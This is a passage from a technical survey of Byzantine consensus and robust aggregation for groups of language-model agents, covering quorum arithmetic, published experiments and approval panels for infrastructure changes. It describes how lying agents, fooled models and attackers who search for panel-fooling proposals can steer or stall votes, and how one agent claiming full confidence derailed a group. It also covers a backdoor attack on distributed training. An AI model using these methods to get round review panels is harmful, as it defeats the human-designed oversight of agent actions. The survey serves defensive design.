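**Replacing the leader.** A client that gets no answer sends its request to all the agents, so the leader can't hide it. Each agent then starts a timer. If the timer runs out before the agent can carry out the request, the agent stops following the leader and asks for the next one in a fixed rotation. Its message includes proof of every recent request that completed the first round. The new leader must propose those requests again under their old numbers, and the other agents check that it has left none out.

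An attacker who controls f agents can't remove a working leader, because removal takes requests from at least f + 1 agents. Because leadership rotates, at most f leaders in a row can be Byzantine. Each failed attempt doubles the time limit, so on a slow network the honest agents eventually wait long enough. But a Byzantine leader that answers just before the limit can slow the group down and keep its position.

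If all n agents take part, the proposal and two voting rounds take 2n(n − 1) messages per request. That is 24 messages for four agents, 84 for seven and 19,800 for 100. A complete vote of seven agents by the generals' procedure takes 1,092 messages, but it collects seven separate verdicts, whereas the 84 messages settle one leader's proposal.

Castro and Liskov's replicated file service was only 3% slower than an ordinary one in normal operation, but the version they measured couldn't yet replace a leader. The replicated service also didn't have to wait for each change to reach a disk, because it relied on the other copies to preserve the data. This may have hidden some of the slowdown caused by the protocol.

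### When crash-only consensus is enough

If agents can crash but never lie, two quorums need to share only one agent, because that agent will report truthfully what it voted for. A group of 2f + 1 agents with a quorum of f + 1 can then tolerate f crashes. In *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Liskov describes how her protocol with Castro grew out of Viewstamped Replication, which tolerates crashes but not lies.

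| Faults to survive | Crash-only group (quorum) | Byzantine group (quorum) | Messages per request in Castro and Liskov's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (2) | 4 (3) | 24 |
| 2 | 5 (3) | 7 (5) | 84 |
| 3 | 7 (4) | 10 (7) | 180 |
| 5 | 11 (6) | 16 (11) | 480 |

For language-model agents, most of the overhead probably comes from running more agents rather than from the messages, since ordinary programs can exchange hundreds of messages in less time than a model takes to read a request. Tolerating two Byzantine agents takes seven agents instead of five, which means 40% more model calls.

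Byzantine consensus is easiest to justify when several organisations each run some of the agents and none trusts another to count the votes. It also makes sense when an attacker might take over some of the machines, or when two parts of a system would do serious damage by acting on conflicting decisions. A company that runs every agent itself can often use a trusted vote counter instead. It then needs only 2f + 1 agents to outvote f liars, but has to protect the counter as carefully as the most powerful agent in the group.

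Byzantine consensus also has little value if attackers have an easier way in. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper, compares using it in that situation to adding security to the front door while leaving the windows open. For example, if every agent's software has the same flaw, one attack can compromise more than f agents at once. Castro and Liskov assume that agents fail independently, and recommend giving each one different software, a different administrator and a different password.

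Some tasks don't require the whole group to agree. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which at least k agents must act together or none should act, such as several predators hunting one prey. Its protocol needs fewer honest agents than full consensus does. The protocol avoided failed attempts at cooperation at least 96% of the time in seven of eight simulated settings, but only about half the time in the eighth.

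### Language models that tried to agree by talking

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether agents can reach agreement through conversation, without a consensus protocol. It used groups of four, eight and 16 agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small open-weight models. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on any one of the starting numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds.

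In 600 runs without attackers, the groups reached a valid consensus only 41.6% of the time. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Most failures were timeouts, so the groups mainly lacked liveness. With no attackers, an ordinary program could solve this task in one exchange by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

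Warning the agents about possible attackers made them less likely to reach a valid consensus, even when there were no attackers. Qwen3-14B agents reached one 75.4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention attackers and 59.1% when it did. Suspicion made the group slower to settle on an answer, though it may be useful to an agent that is judging evidence.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to groups of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate, again mostly by causing timeouts. The groups rarely stopped on an invalid result, but this doesn't show that they would resist steering, because the attackers were told to prevent agreement, not to push for a particular number. The attackers also had to send the same message to everyone, so they couldn't tell different agents different things, as the traitor does in the three-generals problem.

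Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate up to seven attackers, since that makes 22 agents in total and the minimum is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. In one test with six attackers, the honest agents failed to agree in every one of the 30 runs, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

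Anand and Pappas then put a filter between the agents, written in a few lines of ordinary code. Before a model received the other agents' numbers, the filter removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were attackers. With the filter, the groups agreed almost every time. It also worked when it removed six numbers from each end and there were only four, two or no attackers. But these attackers always pushed towards the ends of the range, where the filter cuts. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer attacker could choose numbers within the honest agents' range.

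### Do stronger models do better?

The models in both experiments are far weaker than the best current ones, so 41.6% is not an estimate of how a new system would perform. Stronger models have had mixed results, but those tests used related tasks without attackers rather than Byzantine consensus.

In *Silo-Bench* (2026), groups of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents had to combine information spread among them. They exchanged many messages but often submitted different answers. In one case, 100 agents gave 12 distinct answers, although 86 of them gave the same one. In another, 49 of 50 agents gave the same answer. A two-thirds quorum would have produced a decision in both cases, so a simple vote could have helped groups that failed to reach unanimity through discussion.

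*DPBench* (2026) tested agents that had to share limited resources. When all the agents acted at once, they deadlocked 25% of the time with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked only 13% of the time. When the agents took turns, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs, largely because it waited too often. A rule about who acts when can therefore matter more than the choice of model, though it doesn't help every model.

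Newer results are better but vary widely. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated through a shared store in all 50 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in two of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts over who would pursue which goal. Agents built on five of the seven models resolved more than 90% of the conflicts in the first round, but most conflicts involved only two agents.

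Even a perfect record in such tests is weaker than a proof. By the 3/N rule, 50 successes in 50 trials still allow a failure rate of about 6%, and no one in those trials was trying to cause a failure. A consensus protocol's guarantee covers every strategy of up to f attackers, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Running the protocol as ordinary code

A designer can get that guarantee by letting models judge requests and leaving the agreement to ordinary programs. But Castro and Liskov's protocol needs deterministic copies, and language models often aren't deterministic. Castro and Liskov had a similar problem with clock readings, which differ slightly between machines. In their file service, the leader proposes a time, and the agents replace it only if it isn't later than the times already used. For services in which the other agents must help choose a value, Castro and Liskov describe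 an extra step. The leader collects values from 2f + 1 agents and proposes the whole set, and every agent then calculates the result from that set by the same rule, such as taking the median.

Collecting values in this way also works for verdicts:

1. Each agent's model reads the request and returns a verdict in a fixed format.
2. A program next to the model signs the verdict along with the request's number and sends it to the leader.
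3. The leader's program proposes a set of 2f + 1 signed verdicts, and the agents' programs put this set through the two voting rounds.
4. Every program applies the same decision rule to the set.

The models never have to decide whether the group has agreed or when to stop, which is where the groups in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment stalled. If the models need to discuss the request, they can do so for up to a fixed number of rounds before returning their verdicts.

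One weakness is that the leader chooses which verdicts to include. Suppose two of seven agents are liars and one of the five honest agents is mistaken. In a vote of all seven, the right answer wins four to three. But a Byzantine leader can propose a set with both liars, the mistaken agent and only two of the four correct agents, and the wrong answer wins three to two. Waiting longer for missing verdicts helps only if the leader is honest, because a Byzantine leader can claim they arrived too late.

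Separating the program from the model also limits what an attacker gains by fooling a model. A malicious document might make a model return the wrong verdict, but the program still sends the same verdict to everyone. If attackers can fool models but can't alter the programs, a crash-only protocol is enough to distribute the verdicts. Suppose b models have been fooled and the verdicts of up to c other agents are missing. The remaining n − b − c agents can outvote the fooled ones if

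n > 2b + c.

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two fooled models and two missing verdicts, or three fooled models if every verdict arrives. This assumes that all the other models answer correctly and that no model can use its tools to change the program or read its signing key. A fooled model that can do either makes its agent fully Byzantine.

### One decision, right or wrong

As long as no more than f agents are Byzantine, Byzantine consensus guarantees that the honest agents adopt the same decision, but not that the decision is right. Lamport and colleagues point out that if a faulty sensor gives a meaningless reading, their procedure ensures only that every computer uses the same reading. Similarly, if most of the honest agents endorse a harmful request, the protocol will record their approval. The protocol also doesn't keep the request private, because every agent sees it and a single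 Byzantine agent can leak it.

If more than f agents are Byzantine, the guarantee can fail all at once. Suppose a group of seven is built to tolerate two Byzantine agents but has three, including the leader. The leader can propose X to two of the honest agents and Y to the other two, while all three liars vote for both. Each proposal gets five votes, which is a quorum, so two honest agents carry out X and two carry out Y. The liars can also stop the group by staying silent, because the four honest agents are one short of a quorum. They can also deceive a client without holding a vote, because the client accepts any result that three agents report. The client could prevent this by waiting for five matching reports, but it might then have to wait for a slow agent.

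A group with more than f liars doesn't always fail, because the attackers still have to find a strategy that works. Anand and Pappas's filter kept working beyond the theoretical limit against their simple attackers. A designer shouldn't count on this, but can try to keep Byzantine agents from accumulating. The limit applies to agents that are faulty at the same time, so replacing a faulty agent with a sound one lowers the number that counts toward it. Two conflicting votes signed by the same agent are evidence against it, as with slashing on Ethereum, so an operator who keeps signed messages and checks them for contradictions can find some of the liars before there are too many.

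## Setting the approval threshold when honest agents can be wrong together

If enough honest agents vote for a harmful decision, a consensus protocol records it as reliably as a good one. In the deployment account case, every reviewer followed the rules, but the panel still approved write access it should have refused. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu), which describes the case, adds two quantities to n and f so that a designer can allow for honest mistakes when choosing the quorum.

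### Two budgets for honest mistakes

The safety budget, e, is the number of honest agents that may wrongly endorse the same bad proposal. The liveness budget, u, is the number of honest agents whose support for a good proposal may be missing. Support is missing if the agent wrongly rejects the proposal, abstains, answers too late or returns something that the counting program can't match with the other votes. For instance, a program that compares raw text would treat the same permission as two different ones if two agents listed its fields in different orders. Neither budget includes the f Byzantine agents.

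Both budgets hold only with a stated confidence. If F is the number of honest agents that endorse a bad proposal, e is the smallest number for which

P(F > e) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk that the designer accepts. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 bad proposals. Of these, 950 get at most two honest votes, 40 get three or four, and ten get five or more. A budget of e = 2 then covers 95% of the bad proposals, and e = 4 covers 99%. The definition of u works the same way for good proposals, with its own accepted risk ε.

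### Three conditions on the quorum

The quorum q has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Bad proposals fail.** A bad proposal can get f votes from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken honest ones, so q > f + e.
- **Conflicting proposals can't both pass.** Two quorums share at least 2q − n agents, and at least one of those must be honest, so 2q > n + f. The budget e doesn't appear here because a mistaken honest agent still votes only once.
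- **Good proposals can pass.** If all the Byzantine agents stay silent and u honest votes are missing, n − f − u votes remain, so q ≤ n − f − u.

The condition on conflicting proposals holds whatever mistakes the honest agents make. The other two are guaranteed only when those mistakes stay within their budgets. The probability that both budgets hold is at least 1 − δ − ε. If honest agents make no mistakes (e = u = 0), some quorum satisfies all three conditions whenever n > 3f, the usual requirement for Byzantine consensus.

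The table applies the conditions to ten agents, of which one may be Byzantine.

| Honest agents that may endorse a bad proposal (e) | Smallest quorum that works | Honest votes that may be missing (u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | None | – |

With e = 8, a bad proposal can collect nine votes. Only a unanimity rule would stop it, but that rule would let the Byzantine agent block every good proposal by staying silent.

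A cruder method would treat every honest agent that might be wrong as Byzantine. That requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, or 16 agents for f = 1 and e = 4, when ten are enough. The extra agents are unnecessary because honest agents, even when mistaken, tell all their colleagues the same thing.

If a company has a trusted vote counter that handles one request at a time, it can drop the condition on conflicting proposals. For ten agents with f = 1 and e = 2, the quorum can then fall to four, which allows five missing votes.

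### Copies of one model

Adding copies of a model can't remove the errors that all the copies share, as He and Yu prove. Suppose a flaw makes every copy endorse the same bad proposal with probability c, and the copies have enough votes to meet the quorum on their own. The panel approves the proposal whenever this happens, so it fails with probability at least c however many copies the designer adds. Shared failures set the same kind of floor in the beta-factor model.

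The designer can avoid this particular floor by limiting each model's seats so that its agents and the Byzantine agents together can't fill a quorum. In a group of ten with f = 1 and a quorum of six, no model should have more than four seats. A bad proposal then passes only if a second model also makes a mistake, though different models often make the same mistakes.

### Estimating e from test cases

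He and Yu report no measured value of e for any panel. Their worked example uses invented numbers for two panels of seven, in which one agent may be Byzantine. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2, which requires a quorum of seven, but only four votes are certain to arrive. For a panel drawn from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. The example illustrates the arithmetic but is not evidence that a mixed panel would do that well.

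Existing measurements are less encouraging. In Kohli's test, all nine judges chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 1,000 sentence pairs (2.9%). If each wrong label counted as approval of a bad proposal and the designer accepted a 1% risk, e would be nine, the whole panel, and no quorum would be safe even without a Byzantine agent. Some of those labels are disputable, and labelling sentences is different from reviewing proposals, so a real panel could do better or worse.

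The designer should count joint failures directly, because estimating e from the correlations between pairs of agents takes less effort but can give a figure that is too low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this kind of estimate on 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 5.2% of the mathematics questions, all 67 models were wrong, which is about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations.

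Direct counts rest on few events, however. Chen's 5.2% comes from 17 questions out of 330, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors can also greatly affect a count this small. An early version of Chen's grading program was off by 26 percentage points on one model's accuracy.

He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one failure in a million. Resampling the same test cases doesn't solve this, because it can't produce a larger group of mistaken agents than the largest one in the data.

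He and Yu's procedure also proves less than their definition of a safe workload requires. Under that definition, e must cover every bad proposal in the workload at once, with probability 1 − δ. Their sample calculation checks only that a randomly chosen bad proposal rarely exceeds e. With δ = 5%, one bad proposal in 20 can exceed e. In a workload with 100 bad proposals, up to five could then pass on average if the Byzantine agents vote for them.

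The estimate also depends on whether the agents talk before they vote. If they do, a Byzantine agent can persuade honest ones and raise e, so He and Yu send each agent the request separately. They suggest repeating the measurement every 30 days even if nothing has visibly changed, with human review until the new figures are ready.

### When an attacker chooses the proposals

All these estimates assume that bad proposals arrive roughly at random. Suppose a panel wrongly approves one bad proposal in 1,000. An attacker who submits 700 different ones has about a 50% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can run the same models privately can test proposals on them first and submit only one that passes.

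*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) suggests how far selection can lower accuracy. The researchers asked five open-weight models 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer. The models were right 10% to 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker who keeps only the proposals that fool a panel is screening in much the same way.

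An attacker who picks the cases can invalidate an average estimate, as He and Yu acknowledge. They propose replacing it with a bound that covers everything the attacker could submit, or raising f to include honest agents that the attacker can influence. The bound is much harder to obtain than the average. If testers find a proposal that fools six agents, they know that e is at least six, but if they find none, one may still exist.

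If the designer can't rule out a proposal that fools every honest agent, e equals n − f. The condition q > f + e then becomes q > n, which no quorum can satisfy. An estimate of e therefore helps with a well-meaning operator's accidental mistakes, at risk levels of around 1% or more, but by itself it offers little protection against an attacker who can search for the panel's weaknesses.

### What counting votes can't establish

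He and Yu prove more generally that no rule can guarantee correct approvals if it considers only who voted and how. For example, the reviewers of the deployment account could see the same evidence, cast the same votes and sign the same messages in two different situations. The new permission is safe in one, but in the other an unrecorded link lets the account reach the systems that control the infrastructure. A rule that depends only on the votes must decide the same way in both, so if it approves the safe change, it also approves the dangerous one.

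The proof assumes honest agents can make any pattern of mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how often voting fails. Voting works well in some settings. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose from 12 candidate answers to each reasoning problem. This did better on all seven benchmarks than asking one model to check the candidates or taking one model's most frequent answer, although shared errors still limit its accuracy. On the benchmark where it helped most, it was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the single checker and 36.7% for the most frequent answer.

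Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no such benefit when they polled models for the truth. Besides the exam questions, they used 100 questions each on facts, common sense and future events, and took 25 answers from every model. On the factual questions, majority voting barely changed accuracy for three of the five models and raised it for the others by about two and six points. With so few questions, even six points could be chance. Neither pooling all five models nor weighting answers by the models' stated confidence gave a consistent gain.

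The type of question may explain much of the difference. Mistaken models can give different wrong answers to a reasoning problem, but on a yes-or-no question they all give the same one. A vote on a permission change is also a yes-or-no question, so every mistaken approval counts towards the same bad outcome.

The models may also share tendencies unrelated to knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave them random 32-character strings and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet the choices of some pairs of models had correlations of up to 0.35.

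### Checks from outside the vote

The way out is to add information that doesn't come from the votes. He and Yu accept a measured bound on e as one such addition, but someone has to establish the right answers to the test cases without relying on the panel. The alternatives check the proposal itself:

- **Tests.** The system can apply the change to an isolated copy and try to reach the control systems with the new account.
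- **Proofs.** A program can prove that the new permissions give no access outside a stated list of resources.
- **Trusted checkers.** A fixed rule can reject any deployment account that asks for write access to a protected system, whatever the reviewers say.
- **Independent evidence.** A program can read the live configuration directly instead of relying on a summary supplied by the agent that wants the change.

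Each of these can fail in a different way. A proof covers only the property written down. If that property leaves out a route to the control systems, a change can satisfy it and still be dangerous. A trusted checker needs as much protection as a trusted vote counter. Evidence from a second source adds little if both sources copy the same stale feed.

Tests can pass bad work, and repeated attempts make this worse. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* explains that generating solutions until one passes can't overcome a test's false passes. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are right, and the test passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Among 100 solutions, 20 right ones and four wrong ones pass on average, so a solution that passes is right only 83% of the time, however many the model generates.

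### A panel with specialists and vetoes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes an approval system for cloud infrastructure that includes several of these precautions. In one example, an agent that must free up disk space finds a folder called "active" on a backup volume. It takes the name to mean that backups are still being written, but the folder holds the database's only restore points. The agent has permission to delete the folder, so a rule that checks only permissions would allow the deletion.

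The proposed system handles such a request in these steps:

1. A program scores the possible harm from 0 to 1, based on how much the change affects, how hard it is to undo and how sensitive the data is. Poor evidence raises the score.
2. The program selects two, four or seven reviewers, depending on the score. They have different models and roles, such as security auditor or backup specialist, and the correlation between any two reviewers' past errors must stay below a limit.
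3. Each reviewer works in isolation and can't make changes itself. An approval counts for more if the reviewer has been reliable in the past.
4. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the possible harm. A confident rejection from a critical specialist blocks the request.
5. A separate gate checks the signatures and repeats the selection, so that nobody can substitute more agreeable reviewers. Only then does the change take effect.

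He and Yu tested a prototype on invented requests that they had labelled safe or unsafe. The table compares it with three simpler methods.

| Method | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules without a language model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the full system. The single agent reviewed its own proposal, and the one-model panel used only a small, fast model. That panel's 21.0% is therefore not evidence that adding copies made the review worse.

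The 0.3% figure, which corresponds to two approvals in 600 trials, is also uncertain because the trials covered only 120 unsafe requests, each run five times. Even if the system had rejected all 120, its failure rate on new requests of the same kind could still be as high as about 2.5% by the 3/N rule.

New kinds of requests could be harder to judge. He and Yu generated the test requests from templates for hazards such as deleting the last backup, and the panel included specialists in those hazards. When they replaced the specialists with general reviewers, the system approved 14.8% of the unsafe requests. It might approve unsafe requests at a similar rate when no specialist covers the hazard.

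In a simulation where the reviewers' errors were fully correlated, the system approved 8.4% of unsafe requests. The limit on pairwise correlation may not prevent this, since, as He and Yu note, three or more reviewers can share a failure that doesn't show up in the pairwise figures. The evaluation also didn't include requests written to fool the reviewers. An attacker might start by making a dangerous request look low-risk, because only two reviewers would then check it.

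He and Yu keep fixed rules as the first line of defence and use the panel for questions that the rules can't settle. The rules missed about a third of the unsafe requests, but a fixed rule applies regardless of any instructions hidden in a log. The designer can add a rule that blocks any deletion until a program has successfully restored a separate backup. The folder of restore points would then survive even if every reviewer misread its name.

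## Filtering and combining answers so that a few agents cannot drag the result

A panel that approves or rejects requests only has to count votes. Other groups combine numbers, choices among several options or written arguments, where a single extreme or persuasive answer can have more effect than one vote.

Suppose five agents estimate how many hours a repair will take. Four honest agents report 10, 10, 11 and 12, and the fifth reports 1,000. The mean is 208.6, so one liar has made the estimate useless. The *median*, the middle report in sorted order, is 11. The *trimmed mean*, which here drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is also 11.

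A smaller lie can still work. The median of the four honest reports is 10.5 hours. If two colluding agents each report 13, the median of all six reports rises to 11.5. An outlier filter would not remove the false reports, because 13 is only one hour above the highest honest report. If the owner replaces the machine whenever the estimate exceeds 11 hours, the two agents have changed the decision.

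The two liars would have gained nothing by reporting a million, because the median of 10, 10, 11, 12 and any two larger numbers is 11.5. Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but liars can still push the result in the direction they want.

### What a robust average guarantees

The *breakdown point* of an average is the smallest share of the reports an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. For the mean, one report is enough. A trimmed mean that drops k reports from each end withstands k false ones but not k + 1. The median of five reports withstands two false ones. No average can withstand false reports from half the group, because if half the agents report 10 and half report 1,000, no one can tell from the numbers which half is honest.

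Below the breakdown point, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, but that range may be wide. If f liars all report high values, the median moves up by f/2 places in the honest agents' ordering. The table shows how far this shifts the median in a large group whose honest reports follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

| Share of liars | How far they can move the median |
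|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ |

As the group grows, the honest agents' random errors cancel out, but the liars' effect on the result doesn't shrink if their share of the group stays the same. The designer can reduce this effect by making the spread of the honest reports, σ, smaller, for example with clearer instructions. Giving every agent the same data would also reduce the spread, but the honest agents could then all make the same mistake.

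When each report consists of several numbers, taking the median of each number separately can give an absurd result. Suppose three agents each propose how to divide a budget of 100 among three teams, and each gives everything to a different team. The median for every team is zero. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and here it gives each team 33.3. A distant report pulls the geometric median no harder than a near one, whereas a report's pull on the mean grows with distance. Like the ordinary median, the geometric median breaks down only when half the reports are false.

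### Small lies in many places

In distributed learning, many computers train one model together. Each proposes a change to every parameter, and a server combines the proposals. Researchers had designed robust ways to combine them, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch et al., 2019) showed that an attacker could get past all the defences existing at the time by making limited changes to many parameters. The attacker could use this to disrupt training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

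Many small changes to a proposal are hard to filter out. Suppose each proposal contains d numbers, and honest proposals vary with standard deviation σ in each. A typical honest proposal is then about σ√d away from the honest average, while a false proposal that shifts every number by 0.3σ from that average is only 0.3σ√d away. With a million numbers, those distances are 1,000σ and 300σ, so a filter that discards the most distant proposals would discard honest ones first.

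Researchers responded with defences that use each computer's history. An honest computer's random errors largely cancel over time, while an attacker's steady push in one direction doesn't. If every computer sends a running average of its own proposals, the honest averages lie closer together, so an attacker can't stray as far from them without standing out. Agents that forecast the same quantity every day could use this approach, but it can't help with a single decision with no history.

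### When each agent hears only its neighbours

Taking a median of the whole group requires every report to reach the same place. In a large network, an agent may hear only a few neighbours, and if agents simply average what they hear, one stubborn agent can eventually pull everyone to its value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule called W-MSR that prevents this. Let f be the largest number of liars among any honest agent's neighbours. In each round, an honest agent takes these steps:

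1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It removes the f highest values that are above its own. If fewer than f are above its own, it removes all of them.
3. It does the same with the lowest values that are below its own.
4. It averages its own value with the values that remain.

With f = 1, an agent that holds 11 and hears 10, 10, 12 and 1,000 removes the 1,000 and one of the 10s. Its new value is the average of 11, 10 and 12, which is 11.

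The value of an honest agent that follows this rule never leaves the range of the honest values. If the agent keeps a value above its own, it has removed f others that are at least as high. Those f + 1 values can't all come from liars, so some honest agent has a value at least as high as the one it kept. The same argument applies to low values.

The agents may still fail to agree, even if they are all honest. For example, six agents could form two triangles, where A, B and C all hear one another, and so do X, Y and Z. Three more links join A to X, B to Y and C to Z. The agents in the first triangle start at 0 and those in the second at 10. With f = 1, A hears 0 from B and C and 10 from X, and it removes the 10. Every agent likewise discards the value from its only neighbour in the other triangle, so no agent ever changes its value. LeBlanc and colleagues give a similar example with eight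 agents. Such networks are well connected by the usual measure. In the six-agent network, an attacker would have to remove three agents to disconnect the rest.

Adding the links A–Y, B–Z and C–X solves the problem. Each agent now has two neighbours in the other triangle and ignores at most one of them. The table shows what happens if X is a liar that always reports 10 and the honest agents give equal weight to every value they keep.

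| Round | A, B and C | Y and Z | X (liar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5.83 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.27 | 5.14 | 10 |
| Eventually | 4.64 | 4.64 | 10 |

LeBlanc and colleagues proved exactly which networks work if there are at most f liars in total and each liar sends the same value to everyone. The designer considers every pair of groups of agents that don't overlap. For each pair, one of two things must hold:

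- every agent in one of the groups has at least f + 1 neighbours outside its own group;
- at least f + 1 agents, counted across both groups, have that many neighbours outside their own group.

The network with 12 links passes for f = 1 because at least one of any two groups has at most three members, and each of those members has at least two neighbours outside the group. The network with nine links fails because no agent has two neighbours outside its triangle.

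Liars that send different values to different neighbours may require more links. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), it is enough if at least one group in every such pair contains an agent with 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. But 2f outside neighbours aren't always enough, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022). For six agents and f = 1, linking every agent to every other meets the 2f + 1 condition.

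Checking a network directly means checking every pair of groups, which is 301 pairs for six agents and about 1.7 billion for 20. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) used a computer proof checker to verify the rule and its network conditions.

The proof covers agents that calculate an average. If a filter only decides which numbers a language model reads, the model can still output any number, so ordinary code has to do the averaging as well as the filtering to keep the mathematical guarantee. The filter that Anand and Pappas placed between small language models worked well in practice when every agent received messages from every other agent. On a sparser network that met the theoretical condition for up to four attackers, the models usually agreed even without a filter, so it added little.

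### Scoring answers and taking the median score

Robust averages can also help a group choose among written answers if agents first turn the answers into numbers. Jo and Park (2025) do this with DecentLLMs, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Several workers answer a question without seeing one another's answers. Separate evaluators then give each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange scores, take the geometric median of each answer's scores, and choose the answer with the highest result.

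The system assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest and that messages arrive within a known time. On 100 exam questions, it chose the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 64% for a two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50% for a majority vote on one. But Jo and Park simplified the comparison by assuming that the two-thirds vote would accept an answer about a third of the way down the ranking and the majority vote would accept one about halfway down, so real votes might do better or worse.

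Jo and Park also tested how many lying evaluators the system could withstand on one question. Eight evaluators were honest, and the liars gave full marks to one bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a right answer with up to six liars, but with seven it chose the bad one.

At that point, honest evaluators still had an eight-to-seven majority. The breakdown point doesn't rule this out, because an attacker can push one answer above another without being able to move its score without limit. By my calculation from the published scores, an ordinary median of the total scores would have done better in this example, putting two right answers first with 66 points each and leaving the bad one with 39.

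The geometric median probably failed because the liars all reported the same five numbers and so pulled it in the same direction, while the honest evaluators' differing scores pulled it in slightly different directions.

The bad answers were also easy to recognise, because Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. Even so, the honest evaluators made mistakes. With only one lying evaluator, one wrong answer scored 83 and one right answer scored about 56. Robust averaging limits the damage from a few lying evaluators, but it can't correct a misjudgement that most evaluators share.

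### Six bad agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, weight answers by confidence instead. In their method, CP-WBFT, each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. Confidence comes either from the agent's own statement or from a classifier applied to the model's internal activations.

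With the classifier, a fully connected group of seven agents reached 100% accuracy on mathematics and safety questions even though six of them were "Byzantine". This seems to contradict the rule that, without signatures, agents can't guarantee agreement if a third or more of them lie.

This result is consistent with the one-third bound, which concerns fully Byzantine agents that could also falsify their confidence. The six bad agents didn't lie. They followed the protocol but ran Llama 3 8B, a slightly weaker model than the honest agent's Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues tested ten questions per task, chosen because stronger models tended to get them right and weaker ones wrong. The classifier had learned to recognise correct answers from a model's activations, and it had access to the bad agents' activations. The method could therefore succeed against these six mistaken agents and still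 fail against a single agent that lied.

The rule for combining answers makes such a failure likely. If six agents choose one answer with a confidence of 0.90 and a seventh chooses another with 0.95, the seventh agent's answer wins. A single agent that can state its own confidence can therefore steer the group by claiming 1.0.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with groups of seven agents, one of which lied by claiming full confidence in wrong answers. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the four strongest agents in a fully connected group were right 78% of the time before the exchange, but afterwards none of the seven answered any problem correctly.

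### Agents that screen their neighbours' messages

Lee and colleagues propose a method called *Self-Anchored Consensus*, in which an agent ignores what its neighbours claim about their own reliability:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores them itself.
3. Among the neighbours that scored below its own answer, it discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number f.
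4. It revises its answer using the messages that remain, then repeats the process from step 2.

The network must be dense enough that discarding f neighbours never leaves an agent without messages or splits the group. The method also assumes that the question has a checkable answer and that the agents can recognise a good one. Any message an agent keeps scores at least as well as the message from the lowest-scoring reliable agent, but it may still come from a lying agent. An overconfident agent can also discard the neighbours that are right.

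The table compares the two methods in fully connected groups of seven. The first three rows have four strong agents, two weaker ones and one liar. The last row has four strong agents and three liars.

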